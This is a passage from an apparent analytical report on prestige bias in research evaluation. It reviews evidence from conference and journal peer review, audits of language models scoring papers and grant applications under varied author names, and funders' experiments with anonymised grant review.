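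In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues had 530 submissions to an academic conference scored by reviewers who saw the authors' names and by reviewers who didn't. Reviewers who saw names favored papers with senior co-authors. The two groups agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions, but much of that disagreement was ordinary noise, since any two groups of reviewers will disagree a lot. When the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS ran some papers through two separate committees, the results suggested that a second committee would have accepted only an estimated 38% to 64% of the same papers. Scores given with and without names predicted eventual publication about equally well. In an earlier version of the paper, Pleskac and colleagues concluded that reviewers' preferences about authors were not based on well-calibrated beliefs.

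Fisher and colleagues (1994) found something different in a small experiment. They randomly hid author names on 57 papers submitted to a paediatrics journal, and Snodgrass reports that authors with more publications got better scores from the blind reviewers but not from reviewers who saw names. The experienced authors may have written better papers, and some reviewers who recognised them may have scored them lower for it. With 57 papers, the result could also be due to chance.

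### How well blinding hides an author

Reviewers can sometimes identify an author whose name has been removed. The studies that Snodgrass surveys found that blinding worked between 53% and 79% of the time. In Blank's experiment, in which an assistant removed names from the first pages only, referees correctly identified who wrote 45.6% of the blinded papers. In some fields, most people who try to guess do badly. Uchida's blind reviewers, who could name an author if they wished, were wrong more often than right.

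Blinding fails more often for well-known authors. In a study of five biomedical journals, Justice and colleagues (1998) showed some reviewers the authors' names and hid them from others. Blinding worked for 53% of manuscripts when the reviewer who saw the names was familiar with the author, and for 79% when that reviewer was not. Tomkins and colleagues report that Hill and Provost (2003) could identify 40% to 50% of authors with software, and 80% of those with at least 100 earlier papers.

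Such leaks make the effect of a name look smaller than it is, because some supposedly blind reviewers know the name anyway. They may also partly explain why Blank found that hiding names made little difference to economists at the top universities, since many referees may still have recognised them.

Preprints have made the problem worse. A preprint is a version of a paper that the authors post online, often before any journal or conference has reviewed it. The American Economic Association, which publishes the journal Blank studied, stopped hiding authors' names in 2011. One reason it gave, Inside Higher Ed reported, was that search engines were making double-blind review less effective.

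### What conference records show

Many alignment researchers build their publication records at machine-learning conferences, so a prestige effect there can affect the CVs that funders read. The largest bodies of evidence on these conferences are the conferences' own records, which involve no random assignment.

*The Physical Review* accepted 91% of papers from the foremost physics departments between 1948 and 1956 and 72% of those from other universities, but these figures cannot show whether the gap reflects status or better papers. Seeber and Bacchelli (2017), in *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, looked at 21,535 papers from 71 leading computer-science conferences. Conferences that showed reviewers the authors' names published a smaller share of papers by newcomers, even after allowing for differences such as size and reputation. The shortfall was largest for people who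 were new to the conference but had published a lot elsewhere. Fame cannot easily explain that, since these researchers were experienced. The pattern fits better with reviewers favouring people they know from the same community, which would be affiliation bias. But the study covered only accepted papers, and outsiders may have submitted less often to such conferences.

ICLR showed reviewers the authors' names until 2017 and hid them from 2018. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, examined 5,027 ICLR submissions. Using a standard regression, they found no significant change in how strongly scores rose with prestige (p = 0.68). When they instead divided the papers into thirds by the authors' past citations, the average score fell significantly in the top third after the switch but didn't change in the other two. Acceptance decisions didn't change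 either, probably because ICLR accepted about half of its submissions and most papers in the top third were good enough to be accepted without reviewers seeing the authors' names.

Sun and colleagues also found that reviewers disagreed with one another more once ICLR hid authors' names, as one would expect if they had all been relying on the same signal. The papers ICLR rejected in 2018 gained fewer citations over two years than those it rejected in 2017, which suggests that blind reviewers were better at identifying weaker papers. But Sun and colleagues note that blind reviewers may instead have been harder on new and unusual work, which tends to gain citations slowly. Because the study compares one year with the next, other changes at ICLR could also explain the differences.

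A later change at ICLR seems to have mattered more for acceptance. In 2020 the conference replaced its ten-point rating scale with four possible scores. Before that, papers whose authors ranked ten percentiles lower in prestige were about 3 percentage points less likely to be accepted. Afterwards the link between prestige and acceptance was significantly weaker. A coarser scale may leave reviewers less room to add a small bonus for a respected author, though this again compares two years.

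### The premium for a visible reputation at ICLR 2026

ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers but lets authors post preprints before review. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this policy to study more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. They counted a paper as "open" in practice if its preprint appeared before review began, and as "blind" if none appeared before the decisions. They left out papers whose preprints appeared in between.

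Their model starts from an author's reputation, which they write as π. A blind reviewer cannot see π, so the model assumes that this reviewer treats every author as having the average reputation, π̄. An open reviewer uses π itself. The expected scores are then:

blind score = expected quality at π + γ × π̄

open score = expected quality at π + γ × π

γ measures how many points a reviewer adds for each step of visible reputation. Subtracting one line from the other removes quality and leaves the premium that an author gets from being visible:

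premium = γ × (π − π̄)

In this model, the premium is positive for authors above the average and negative for those below it, so showing reviewers the authors' names shifts points from less established authors to more established ones. The model assumes this symmetry, but the ICLR switch in 2018 did not show it, since only the top third of authors lost anything.

To estimate γ, Zhao and colleagues compared how steeply scores rise with institutional reputation under open and blind review. Better institutions may produce better papers, so some rise is likely even under blind review, and γ is the extra rise under open review. They sorted institutions into ten tiers, mostly by a world university ranking, and averaged the tiers of each paper's authors. Scores rose by 0.071 points per tier under open review and 0.050 under blind review, so γ is 0.021, which is statistically significant (p = 0.008).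 When they used only the first author's institution, the difference was 0.007 and not significant (p = 0.31).

These numbers are small. Over the nine steps from the bottom tier to the top, they add up to between 0.06 and 0.19 points on a scale that runs from 0 to 10 in increments of two. If a paper has four reviewers and one of them raises their score by two points, the paper's average rises by 0.5.

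Still, a small effect can matter for a paper near the acceptance threshold. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much reputation changes a paper's chance of reaching each score. The change was largest between 3.5 and 4.5, around the level that separates acceptance from rejection, and tiny near the bottom and top of the scale. Most papers score in the middle, so raising every score by the same amount would move more papers past a middling score than past a very high or low one. The pattern therefore does not mean that reviewers rely more on names when they are undecided.

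The comparison also has a confound. Authors who post preprints are more established than those who don't. On one measure, their universities had an average world rank of 343, against 427 for the blind group. If the strongest groups at prestigious universities are especially likely to post their best work, scores among open papers will rise more steeply with reputation even if no reviewer ever learns a name. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe their estimate as an upper bound. That is not quite safe either, because some reviewers of "open" papers will never have seen the preprint. If only one in four knew who the authors were, the effect on those who knew would be about four times the measured one. Zhao and colleagues also cite a study of five earlier years of ICLR by Zhang and colleagues (2023), which found that posting a preprint early had only a small effect on acceptance, and a similar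 one for authors of high and low reputation. (They ran a simulation with AI reviewers too, but that can't say how human ones behave.)

The acceptance gap in *Bias at the Borderline*, described in the previous section, was also mostly among papers with early preprints. Reviewers gave borderline papers almost the same scores with and without a top-25 author, and the small differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests. So the gap seems to arise after the reviews, when a single area chair has discretion. The two studies are not independent confirmation of each other, because both include ICLR 2026 and both depend on who chooses to post a preprint.

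The gap was widest for authors just below the top. Compared with authors outside the top 25, those at institutions ranked 11 to 25 had an advantage of 1.7 percentage points, while those in the top 10 had an advantage of only 0.5. This resembles Blank's finding about near-top universities. Uchida found a similar pattern: blinding lowered scores mainly for institutions ranked 6 to 20, although the differences between ranks were not significant. Perhaps the best-known groups submit more papers that would score well anyway, and reviewers recognise more of their papers even when names are hidden.

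The study found no evidence that area chairs held some groups of authors to a higher standard, and this result rests on more than citations. The researchers preregistered 27 comparisons across three ways of grouping authors. These also covered novelty, disruptiveness and the venue where rejected papers later appeared. None showed both a lower acceptance rate and better later results for the same group. Simulations suggest that the study could have detected a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations among accepted papers. The result is decent evidence against a large hidden penalty, though, as noted, fame itself may raise citations.

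### Why some estimates are large and others small

Converting the results to odds makes them easier to compare, although the studies did not measure exactly the same thing. For example, Huber and colleagues counted any recommendation other than rejection as a success, while in the WSDM experiment only positive scores counted. The figures for Okike and Blank come from the comparison by Tomkins and colleagues, and the figure for *Bias at the Borderline* is converted from its gap of 3.4 percentage points among papers with early preprints.

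| Study | Prestige signal | Odds multiplied by | A 25% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | Nobel laureate | 3.2 | 52% |
| Okike and colleagues | Two past presidents of a surgeons' academy | 3.1 | 51% |
| Tomkins and colleagues | Top company | 2.10 | 41% |
| Tomkins and colleagues | Famous author | 1.63 | 35% |
| Tomkins and colleagues | Top-50 university | 1.58 | 35% |
| *Bias at the Borderline* | Top-25 institution, preprint posted | about 1.15 | 28% |
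| Blank | Top-50 institution | 1.02 | 25% |

Much of the variation between experiments comes from how widely the compared researchers differ in prominence. The experiments with the largest effects used the most eminent people in a field, whereas a "top-50 university" covers thousands of researchers whom a reviewer may never have heard of. For the same reason, the gap between Huber's 65% rejection rate for the novice and 23% for the laureate is not the typical penalty for being unknown. The rate for the anonymous version was 48%, so the gap combines a penalty for the novice with an advantage for the laureate.

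It also matters whether reviewers notice the name. Huber's reviewers had it on the manuscript. At ICLR, a reviewer has to come across the preprint or look for it to see the name, and the records do not show which reviewers did.

An author's name also changes more decisions when reviewers are unsure about the paper. An odds multiplier of 1.63 raises a 50% chance to 62%, but a 5% chance only to 8%. The finance paper was close to ideal for showing an effect, because reviewers who saw no name were almost evenly split over rejecting it. In a whole conference, many submissions are clearly good or clearly bad, which lowers the average effect.

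Finally, the studies measure different stages of review, and a study of only one stage can miss an effect at another. Huber and Tomkins counted individual reviewers' recommendations, but a conference averages several reviews before deciding. Sun and colleagues found that scores changed but decisions did not. The ICLR borderline study found almost the reverse, with similar scores but different decisions.

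### Papers are not proposals

Nearly all of these reviewers were judging finished work, so they could look at the data, follow the argument and check whether the conclusions held up. A grantmaker reads a plan, whose quality is harder to judge. Under the previous section's model, reviewers give more weight to the applicant's reputation when their reading is noisier, so names should affect scores more for proposals than for papers.

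There is a little support for this within journals. Garfunkel and colleagues (1994) studied the *Journal of Pediatrics*, where reviewers could see who the authors were. Reviewers were less likely to recommend acceptance for authors from lower-ranked institutions among 147 brief reports, but there was no significant relationship among 258 full-length papers. Shorter papers give a reviewer less to go on, though the quality of the brief reports may also have differed between institutions. Cosyne's two-page submissions are the closest thing here to grant applications, but they too mostly described research under way.

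It is also more legitimate to consider a name when judging a grant application than when judging a paper, because a plan's success depends partly on who carries it out. A funder who gave a proven researcher the same boost that Smith received from the finance reviewers might be right. To know how much of that boost was justified, we would need evidence about proposals, such as experiments that hide the names on grant applications.

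## Do language models used as reviewers favour prestige?

Some funders have begun to try language models as reviewers, and prestige bias is easier to test for in a model than in a person. People cannot review the same paper twice without remembering it, so Huber and colleagues had to invite more than 3,000 researchers to compare a few versions of one manuscript. A model keeps no memory between separate requests, so an auditor can submit the same text hundreds of times, change only the name or university on the author line, and attribute any consistent difference in scores to that change.

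Most of these audits used conference and journal papers. One included research grants among several kinds of application, but none used proposals for AI safety research.

### The same paper under different names

Zhao and colleagues audited five language models alongside their study of human ratings at ICLR. They had each model rate four versions of 600 submissions that covered the whole range of human scores. One version had no author line. The others described the author as "a less established researcher with limited prior publications", as a mid-career researcher, or as a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations.

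Four of the five models, all but OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, gave the most established author an average rating 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than the least established, on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10. The difference was 0.5 points for Anthropic's claude-opus-5. The scale moves in steps of two, so a difference of 0.5 is equivalent to one paper in four moving up a step.

Half a point matters more in these models' scores than in human reviewers' scores, because the models' scores are closer together. Papers that humans rated 2.7 got 4.3 to 5.6 from the models, and papers that humans rated 6.4 got 5.7 to 6.5, so the models' scores differed by at most 2.2 points where the human scores differed by 3.7. The size of the effect is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues report an average gap across the five models of 0.32 in one comparison and 0.18 in another, although both seem to use the same instructions and the same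 parts of each paper.

The human and model ratings use the same scale, but we can't tell from these data whether models or people are more biased. Among human reviewers, the gap between the lowest and highest tiers of institutions was 0.06 to 0.19 points wider under open review, compared with an effect of 0.2 to 0.6 points for the models. However, every model read the author description, while some human reviewers may not have known who the authors were. If only one in four did, as in the earlier example, the effect on those who knew would be about 0.24 to 0.76 points, which overlaps with the models' range. The contrast shown to the models was also more extreme, since very few authors have 100,000 citations.

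*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine older or smaller models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. It attached each paper to eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones, then counted how often each group got the better rating. The table shows results for five of the models on papers that ICLR accepted. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons won by the higher-ranked university, won by the lower-ranked one, and tied.

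| Model | Final rating (higher / lower / tie) | Expected rating (higher / lower / tie) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25 / 7 / 67 | not measured |
| QwQ 32B | 23 / 10 / 68 | 50 / 30 / 21 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15 / 6 / 79 | not measured |
| Ministral 8B | 4 / 2 / 94 | 69 / 27 / 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 / 1 / 97 | 57 / 28 / 16 |

The final rating is the single score the model considers most likely. The expected rating averages all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Suppose a model gives a paper a 70% chance of a 6 and a 30% chance of an 8. The final rating is 6 and the expected rating is 6.6. If listing a more prestigious university changes the chances to 60% and 40%, the final rating is still 6, but the expected rating rises to 6.8. Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that training may hide a model's preferences without removing them. But the expected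 rating has two decimal places, so a difference of 0.01 counts as a win. Ministral's 69% shows that the preference is common but does not measure its size.

University rank had a modest effect on accept-or-reject decisions. QwQ 32B moved 21.4% of rejected papers above the acceptance line when they were attributed to a highly ranked university and 17.5% when attributed to a lower-ranked one, a difference of about four percentage points. A strong publication record had a clearer effect. Every model rated a paper higher in at least 20% of comparisons when its author had 100 top-tier publications instead of none, and rarely rated it lower. Some written reviews mentioned the university openly. One called it "a good sign" that the authors were from Carnegie Mellon, and another said that an affiliation with the University of Lagos might mean the researchers lacked resources.

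*Prestige over merit* reports smaller effects, based on 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini about ten papers from the journal *PNAS*, which were given invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or two nearby state universities. A state university affiliation lowered the quality score by about 1% when the model played an editor and 0.6% when it played a reviewer. It also raised the share of reviewer recommendations to reject from 6.7% to 7.2%, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Since *PNAS* had already published all ten papers, few were near the point of rejection, and affiliation might change more decisions about weaker work.

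Naming an author lowered the rate of rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points. If the effects of naming an author and of affiliation are additive, as the study's regression assumes, a paper from one of the state universities still did better than the same paper with no author. But in the audit by Zhao and colleagues, the least established author scored below the anonymous version. The difference may come from the prompts, since Zhao and colleagues told the models that this author had a thin record, while a state university only weakly suggests one. The result from *PNAS* papers is also less certain than it looks, because it compares 80,000 responses with a named author to only 500 without one.

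### Applicants instead of papers

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, had four models give scores from 0 to 10 to applicants for scholarships, jobs, loans, health research grants and public policy projects. In the first of three experiments, applicants from MIT scored 0.30 points higher than otherwise identical applicants from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. That gap could reflect the country as much as the university, so the second experiment added a prestigious university in Mexico and a little-known one in the United States. Being from a prestigious university added 0.19 points, and being from a rich country added 0.13.

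The third experiment varied where the applicant had published. A paper in *Nature* instead of an obscure journal raised the score by 1.94 points, nearly six times the difference between MIT and Guayaquil (0.34). Much of that increase may be justified, because a *Nature* paper is the applicant's own work and so is better evidence about the applicant than a university's name.

For research grants alone, the prestige effect was 0.13 points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.33), which is not statistically significant. The interval is wide because there were few grant scenarios, so the effect could be zero or as large as in the other areas.

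The first experiment also varied whether applicants had Anglo, Latino or Arabic names, which made no significant difference to their scores. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache take this as a sign that developers have trained models not to discriminate by ethnicity but have done nothing similar for universities. *Prestige over merit* reaches much the same view, although neither study tested how training changes a model.

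*Need or Reputation?* shows that the preference can reverse when the task changes. It had five models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one person, a choice that did not involve judging quality. Averaged over the order of the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the requester from the Global South 87% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 80% and GPT-4o 75%. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3n E2B, did so 30% and 15% of the time.

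The large models mostly seemed to respond to poverty. When both countries had the same income, Claude had no significant preference and GPT-4o leaned towards the Global North. GPT-4o and Gemini also nearly always chose a PhD candidate over a tenured professor. Claude was less consistent, and usually chose the professor when the request was for a CV. A funder that asks a model which applicant most needs the money may therefore get a very different ranking than if it asked who is most likely to succeed.

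In a pilot, every model approved every request when given one at a time. The preferences appeared only when the models had to choose between requests, as a funder with a fixed budget must.

### Is the model using information or showing bias?

*Prestige over merit* goes too far in arguing that a name cannot carry any information about the work when the text is identical, and that any difference in scores is therefore bias. Two papers with identical words have the same quality, but an evaluator who sees only one of them, and reads it imperfectly, doesn't know what that quality is. As the earlier model of reputation showed, such an evaluator may reasonably use the author's record to help estimate it.

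If a model uses names only to fill gaps in what it knows about a paper, it should rely on them less as it reads more of the paper. Zhao and colleagues varied how much the models saw. The average difference between the least and most established author was 0.39 points with only the abstract, 0.32 with the introduction added, and 0.32 with the full main text. That small drop fits the gap-filling explanation poorly, unless models judge long texts no better than short ones. There is some evidence that this is the case. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, had models score 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Scores from Google's Gemma 3 27B had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the experts' scores when it read only titles and summaries, and 0.24 when it read the full applications.

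A model's beliefs about prestige may also be wrong. For *Prestige over merit*, a related OpenAI model wrote 8,000 fictitious CVs from only a name, a field and a university. It gave tenure far more often to people at the prestigious universities, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive ones. An evaluator with such beliefs would be practising inaccurate statistical discrimination. But a different model scored the papers, so the CVs are only indirect evidence of that model's beliefs.

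### Which funders use models on applications

Few uses of language models as reviewers are documented, and most are pilots. The la Caixa Foundation in Spain has gone furthest among research funders. Two of its staff, Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer, describe an algorithm that flags immature proposals before peer review so that a human overseer can decide whether to remove them. In one biomedical call, according to Science|Business, the model screened out about one in six applications, and two human reviewers checked whether each rejection was fair. This check can reinstate an unknown applicant whom the model underrated, provided the reviewers don't share the model's biases.

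Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test by a university funder of research on social problems. Several AI agents analysed each proposal, and a final agent ranked the proposals through more than a thousand head-to-head comparisons. On over 200 past applications, the system was about as good as the funder's generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals that the funder eventually supported. Ranking a full pool took two days and cost roughly $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. During the 2025–2026 round, staff also read the AI reports before settling the shortlist, and the reports informed some marginal decisions.

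That test compares the model's choices with the funder's own past choices. If those favoured well-known universities, a model that favoured them too would pass as easily as one that judged only the ideas. Stanford Impact Labs acknowledges that the system might change the shortlist more in some fields or methods than in others, and that it is hard to tell bias from better judgement. The organisation still has people review every proposal.

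*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which six models that can run offline scored 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. The funders did not use the scores. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, had an average correlation of 0.19 with an individual reviewer, compared with 0.24 between one reviewer and another. Its correlation with members of the final funding panels was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panellists. The models saw only the sections on vision and approach, not the one on the team's ability to deliver, so the study provides little evidence of how they would treat an applicant's standing.

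Thelwall and colleagues averaged up to ten scores per application, because this gives a more useful ranking than a single score. The average approximates the expected rating in the table above. If a funder did the same with names visible, its rankings would therefore also reflect small preferences for prestige that a single rounded score can hide.

Other uses are further from research evaluation. MIT Solve found its GPT-4-based system most reliable on objective criteria such as eligibility. In *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, Marques, Duarte and colleagues describe AI-assisted review in two government schemes, one for companies expanding abroad and one for home energy improvements. A simpler tool may also do better. In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Chandan G. (2026) found that a keyword method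 caught 79% of the proposals that fitted a national call's priorities, substantially more than a language model did.

Among AI safety funders, Manifund is the clearest example of using a language model as a reviewer, though the evidence is only of experiments, not of a model deciding who gets money. Its staff built Manival, a tool that searches the web for information on criteria such as the "domain expertise of project leads" and has Claude turn the results into an overall score. Manifund expected the tool to be useful mainly for flagging projects worth a closer look. One commenter tried it on an applicant they were familiar with and found that it deducted points for a lack of information about the team, although the application contained plenty.

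Manival could also carry existing reputations into its scores. Manifund suggested using it to simulate how a respected grantmaker, such as Joe Carlsmith, would judge a project. It also suggested searching for signs that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had funded a project and later declined to fund it again. Either use would make the score depend partly on the views of prominent people and funders, or on the model's estimate of those views.

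In 2026, a member of Manifund's staff asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, to rank the platform's past regrants by how well they had turned out. Manifund then featured six of the top eight in an appeal to donors. The ranking could not affect who received those grants, but a model that judges success in retrospect may favour grantees who have since become well known.

### What hiding the names would and would not fix

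One advantage of hiding names from a model rather than a human reviewer is that the funder controls exactly what text the model receives, whereas a human may have heard the applicant speak at a conference. *Prestige over merit* recommends hiding names rather than telling the model to ignore them, because earlier studies found that such instructions often make only a superficial difference.

But a model can sometimes work out who wrote a text. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers, even though the journal published them after the model's training data ended. It had probably seen the titles and authors in preprints or news coverage. It stopped recognising the papers only after their titles and abstracts were reworded. Unpublished grant applications are harder to recognise, but they often describe the applicant's earlier papers, which a model may know. A model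 that can search the web, as Manival does, could look up the ones it doesn't know.

Anonymous applications can still contain signs of prestige, such as mentions of a *Nature* paper, a large computing cluster or a collaboration with a leading AI company. In experiments by Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, a *Nature* paper affected scores far more than the university did. Polished writing may also help. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues (2024) in which AI reviewers favoured polished text, and applicants at wealthy institutions are more likely to have colleagues or professional staff who edit their proposals.

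If a funder that used to favour a few universities trains a model on its past decisions, the model could learn to prefer the topics and methods common at those universities. Hiding names would not remove that preference.

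## What happens when grant applications are judged with and without names

Several funders of research in medicine, chemistry, astronomy and other general science have hidden applicants' names from human reviewers, and others have changed how much weight reviewers may give to an applicant's standing. No AI safety funder seems to have published a comparable test.

### What a funder is buying

Since a grant pays for future work, some funders formally score the applicant along with the plan. Canada's main science funder, for example, bases a third of each score on the researcher's excellence. In *Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation*, an interview study from France, one reviewer objected to masking names because a team can write a good proposal without having the resources to carry it out.

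Hiding applicants' names can remove useful information along with any bias. To learn which mattered more, a funder would have to track how the projects it funded under each system turned out, and few have done so.

A small difference in scores matters more when a funder supports a smaller share of applications. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that something lowers one group's scores by a fifth of a standard deviation, which statisticians usually call a small effect. If the cut-off stays where it is, the group's success rate falls from 50% to 42% when the funder supports half of all applications, and from 20% to 15% when it supports a fifth. The Alignment Project funded at most 7.5% of applications. At that rate, the group's success rate would fall to 5%, so it would lose a third of its grants.

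### Removing names from NIH applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds about 11,000 of the 55,000 research applications it receives each year, according to *Blinding peer review* (Taffe, 2021). Between 2000 and 2006, Black applicants were 55% as likely as white applicants to win a grant, and NIH commissioned an experiment to see whether hiding applicants' identities would narrow the gap. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

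The experiment used 1,200 real applications for the R01, NIH's main research grant. Black investigators wrote 400 of them. Another 400 came from white investigators and matched the first group on earlier score, career stage, the institution's NIH funding and other features. The last 400 were randomly selected from white investigators' applications. Staff made a second version of every application without names or institutions. Six new reviewers then scored each application, three using the original and three the redacted version. NIH scores run from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

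| Applications from | Average score, names shown | Average score, names removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black investigators | 4.13 | 4.17 | 0.04 worse |
| White investigators, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 | 0.16 worse |
| White investigators, random | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.25 worse |

Removing names cut the racial gap by about half, because white investigators' scores got worse while Black investigators' scores hardly changed. But the preregistered test, which compared the effect of redaction on the two matched groups, was not significant (p = 0.17), while the same test with the random group was. Nakamura and colleagues put more weight on the similar pattern in both comparisons than on the p-values. The two comparisons are not independent, because both use the same 400 applications from Black investigators.

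One explanation is a halo effect, in which a good general impression of an applicant raises the score for everything else. Established researchers, who are disproportionately white, would lose that advantage when their names were removed. The other explanation is that redaction made the applications harder to understand. Applicants didn't know that anyone would read their proposals without their names, so a leader in some technique may have relied on their name instead of describing the method. In that case the effect would fade once applicants learned to write for blind reviewers. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, and it did not compare the scores with what the projects later produced.

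A separate experiment put invented names on R01 applications, some typical of white Americans and some of Black Americans. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* reports that the experimenters found "little to no race or gender bias" but did not systematically check whether reviewers had guessed the purpose. Invented applicants have no reputation, so this result does not rule out reviewers favoring well-known investigators.

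Nakamura and colleagues also found a large gap between institutions. Applications from the fifth of institutions with the least NIH funding scored about 0.6 points worse, after allowing for race, career stage and some other differences. This estimate pools reviews with and without names, so it does not show how much of the gap came from reviewers seeing the institution's name. Reviewers who guessed that an applicant's institution had little NIH funding scored the application about 0.4 points worse still. But they guessed after scoring, so some may have guessed low funding because they disliked the proposal.

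Reviewers of the redacted versions correctly named the investigator or research group 22% of the time. Redacting each application took two to eight hours, and checking it took another two to four. Doing this for 55,000 applications a year would take at least 220,000 hours. Funders that have adopted blind review for real decisions have mostly asked applicants to anonymise their own proposals.

### Funders that start with anonymous proposals

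The clearest evidence on institutional prestige comes from the Arnold and Mabel Beckman Foundation, which gives awards to young chemists and life scientists in the United States. Starting with the 2021 awards, its first-stage reviewers saw only a technical proposal without the applicant's name or institution. Later stages, including interviews, still used names. *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications* (Hultgren, Patras and Hicks, 2024) compared the years before and after the change.

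About a third of applicants came from 25 top-ranked institutions on a list that combined several published rankings. Those institutions won an average of 75% of the awards before the change and 45% afterwards. At the first stage, applicants from the top ten were 1.6 times as likely as the average applicant to be invited to submit a full proposal before the change, and 1.2 times as likely afterwards. For applicants from institutions outside the combined ranking, the figure rose from 0.70 to 0.88.

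Such a large shift probably wasn't chance, although it rests on 38 awards before the change and 32 after it. Hultgren and colleagues take it as evidence of prestige bias, but along with the names, the foundation removed a short CV and a list of the applicant's other funding from the first stage. Some of the top institutions' advantage may therefore have come from better publication records. The foundation also appointed new reviewers each year, told them that it was studying prestige bias, and received fewer applications during the pandemic. Hultgren and colleagues do not report whether the new winners did better or worse work than the old ones would have done.

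Denmark's Villum Foundation has used anonymous review since 2017 in the Villum Experiment, a programme for unorthodox ideas. Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment* describes grants of up to 2 million Danish kroner for up to two years. Three members of a 21-person panel score each anonymous proposal independently. The panel's scientists have no connection to Danish research, so they are less likely to recognise an applicant. Each panel member can also cast one decisive vote for a favourite, which Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* calls a "golden ticket".

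No one looks at the CVs until the panel has ranked the proposals. Screeners can then disqualify applicants who lack the expertise for their project, but they can't change the ranking. According to Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025*, every applicant the panel put forward in earlier rounds passed this check, which partly answers the French reviewer's worry about feasibility. But the check may be lenient, and a funder takes a smaller risk on a person by funding a two-year project than by funding a new institute.

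*Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) examines differences in funding between men and women in the Villum Experiment. The preprint, *Does double-blind peer review effectively correct for gender disparities in research funding?*, covers more than 2,000 applications and reports that small differences can persist even when the blinding works, probably because of the make-up of the applicant pool. The study is evidence that a funder can keep reviewers from knowing who applied, but it did not test the effect of prestige.

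Much of the evidence from the Hubble Space Telescope also concerns gender. Astronomers submit proposals to compete for observing time on Hubble, and Reid (2014), in *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection*, found that proposals led by men had the higher success rate in each of eleven consecutive rounds. In 2018 the institute that allocates the time introduced "dual-anonymous" (double-blind) review. *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2020) reports that in the first such round women succeeded 8.7% of the time and men 8.0%, the first time in 18 years that women had the higher rate.

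The reversal did not last. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024), a study of proposals for the European telescope XMM-Newton, notes that men did better again in the Hubble rounds of 2019 to 2021. A companion study of the INTEGRAL telescope, also titled *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024), puts the remaining difference at 9.3%. This must be a relative figure, because the gap was less than three percentage points even shortly before the reform, when the rates were 25.1% for men and 22.2% for women. That earlier gap was about 12% in relative terms, so the improvement was modest. A committee of astronomers still cites Hubble in recommending blind review for journals in *Recommended Actions for the American Astronomical Society* (2025). The committee notes that women in astronomy are more likely to be at an early career stage or at less prestigious institutions, so the gender figures may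 partly reflect prestige, but only indirectly.

### Keeping the names and changing the scores

NIH kept names visible to reviewers and instead simplified its review criteria for most research project applications due from 25 January 2025. It did so partly because of what *Progress on Implementation of the Simplified Review Framework* (NIH, 2025) calls "the potential for reputational bias". Reviewers used to give separate scores from 1 to 9 for the investigator and the "environment", meaning the institution. They now make a single yes-or-no judgement about whether the necessary expertise and resources are in place. They still give scores from 1 to 9 for the importance of the research and for its rigour and feasibility.

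In early results published by NIH, Jacobson (2026, *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*) estimated how strongly the score for each part of the review predicted reviewers' overall scores, using about 10,500 applications from before the change and a similar number from after it. A weight of 0.65 means that a change of one standard deviation in that part's score predicts a change of 0.65 standard deviations in the overall score if the other parts' scores stay the same.

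| What reviewers judged | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Approach (now rigour and feasibility) | 0.654 | 0.558 |
| Significance | 0.253 | 0.464, as part of importance |
| Innovation | 0.090 | included in importance |
| Investigator | 0.048 | 0.021, as part of expertise and resources |
| Environment | 0.009 | included in expertise and resources |

The weight given to investigator and environment fell, but it was already small. Reed (2026), in *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*, cites similar older figures for more than 123,000 applications from 2010 to 2013, with approach counting for far more than the investigator.

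Reputation may never have mattered much at NIH, or it may have worked through the other scores, because a reviewer who admires an applicant is likely to think better of the applicant's methods too. In the second case, the regression would attribute some of reputation's effect to the methods, and the reform would leave most of the problem in place, since the name is still on the application. The best test would be to compare success rates for less well-known institutions before and after the change, but neither Jacobson nor Reed reports these. NIH's *Learn What Reviewers Say About Implementing the Simplified Review Framework* (2026) offers only video excerpts from interviews with panel chairs.

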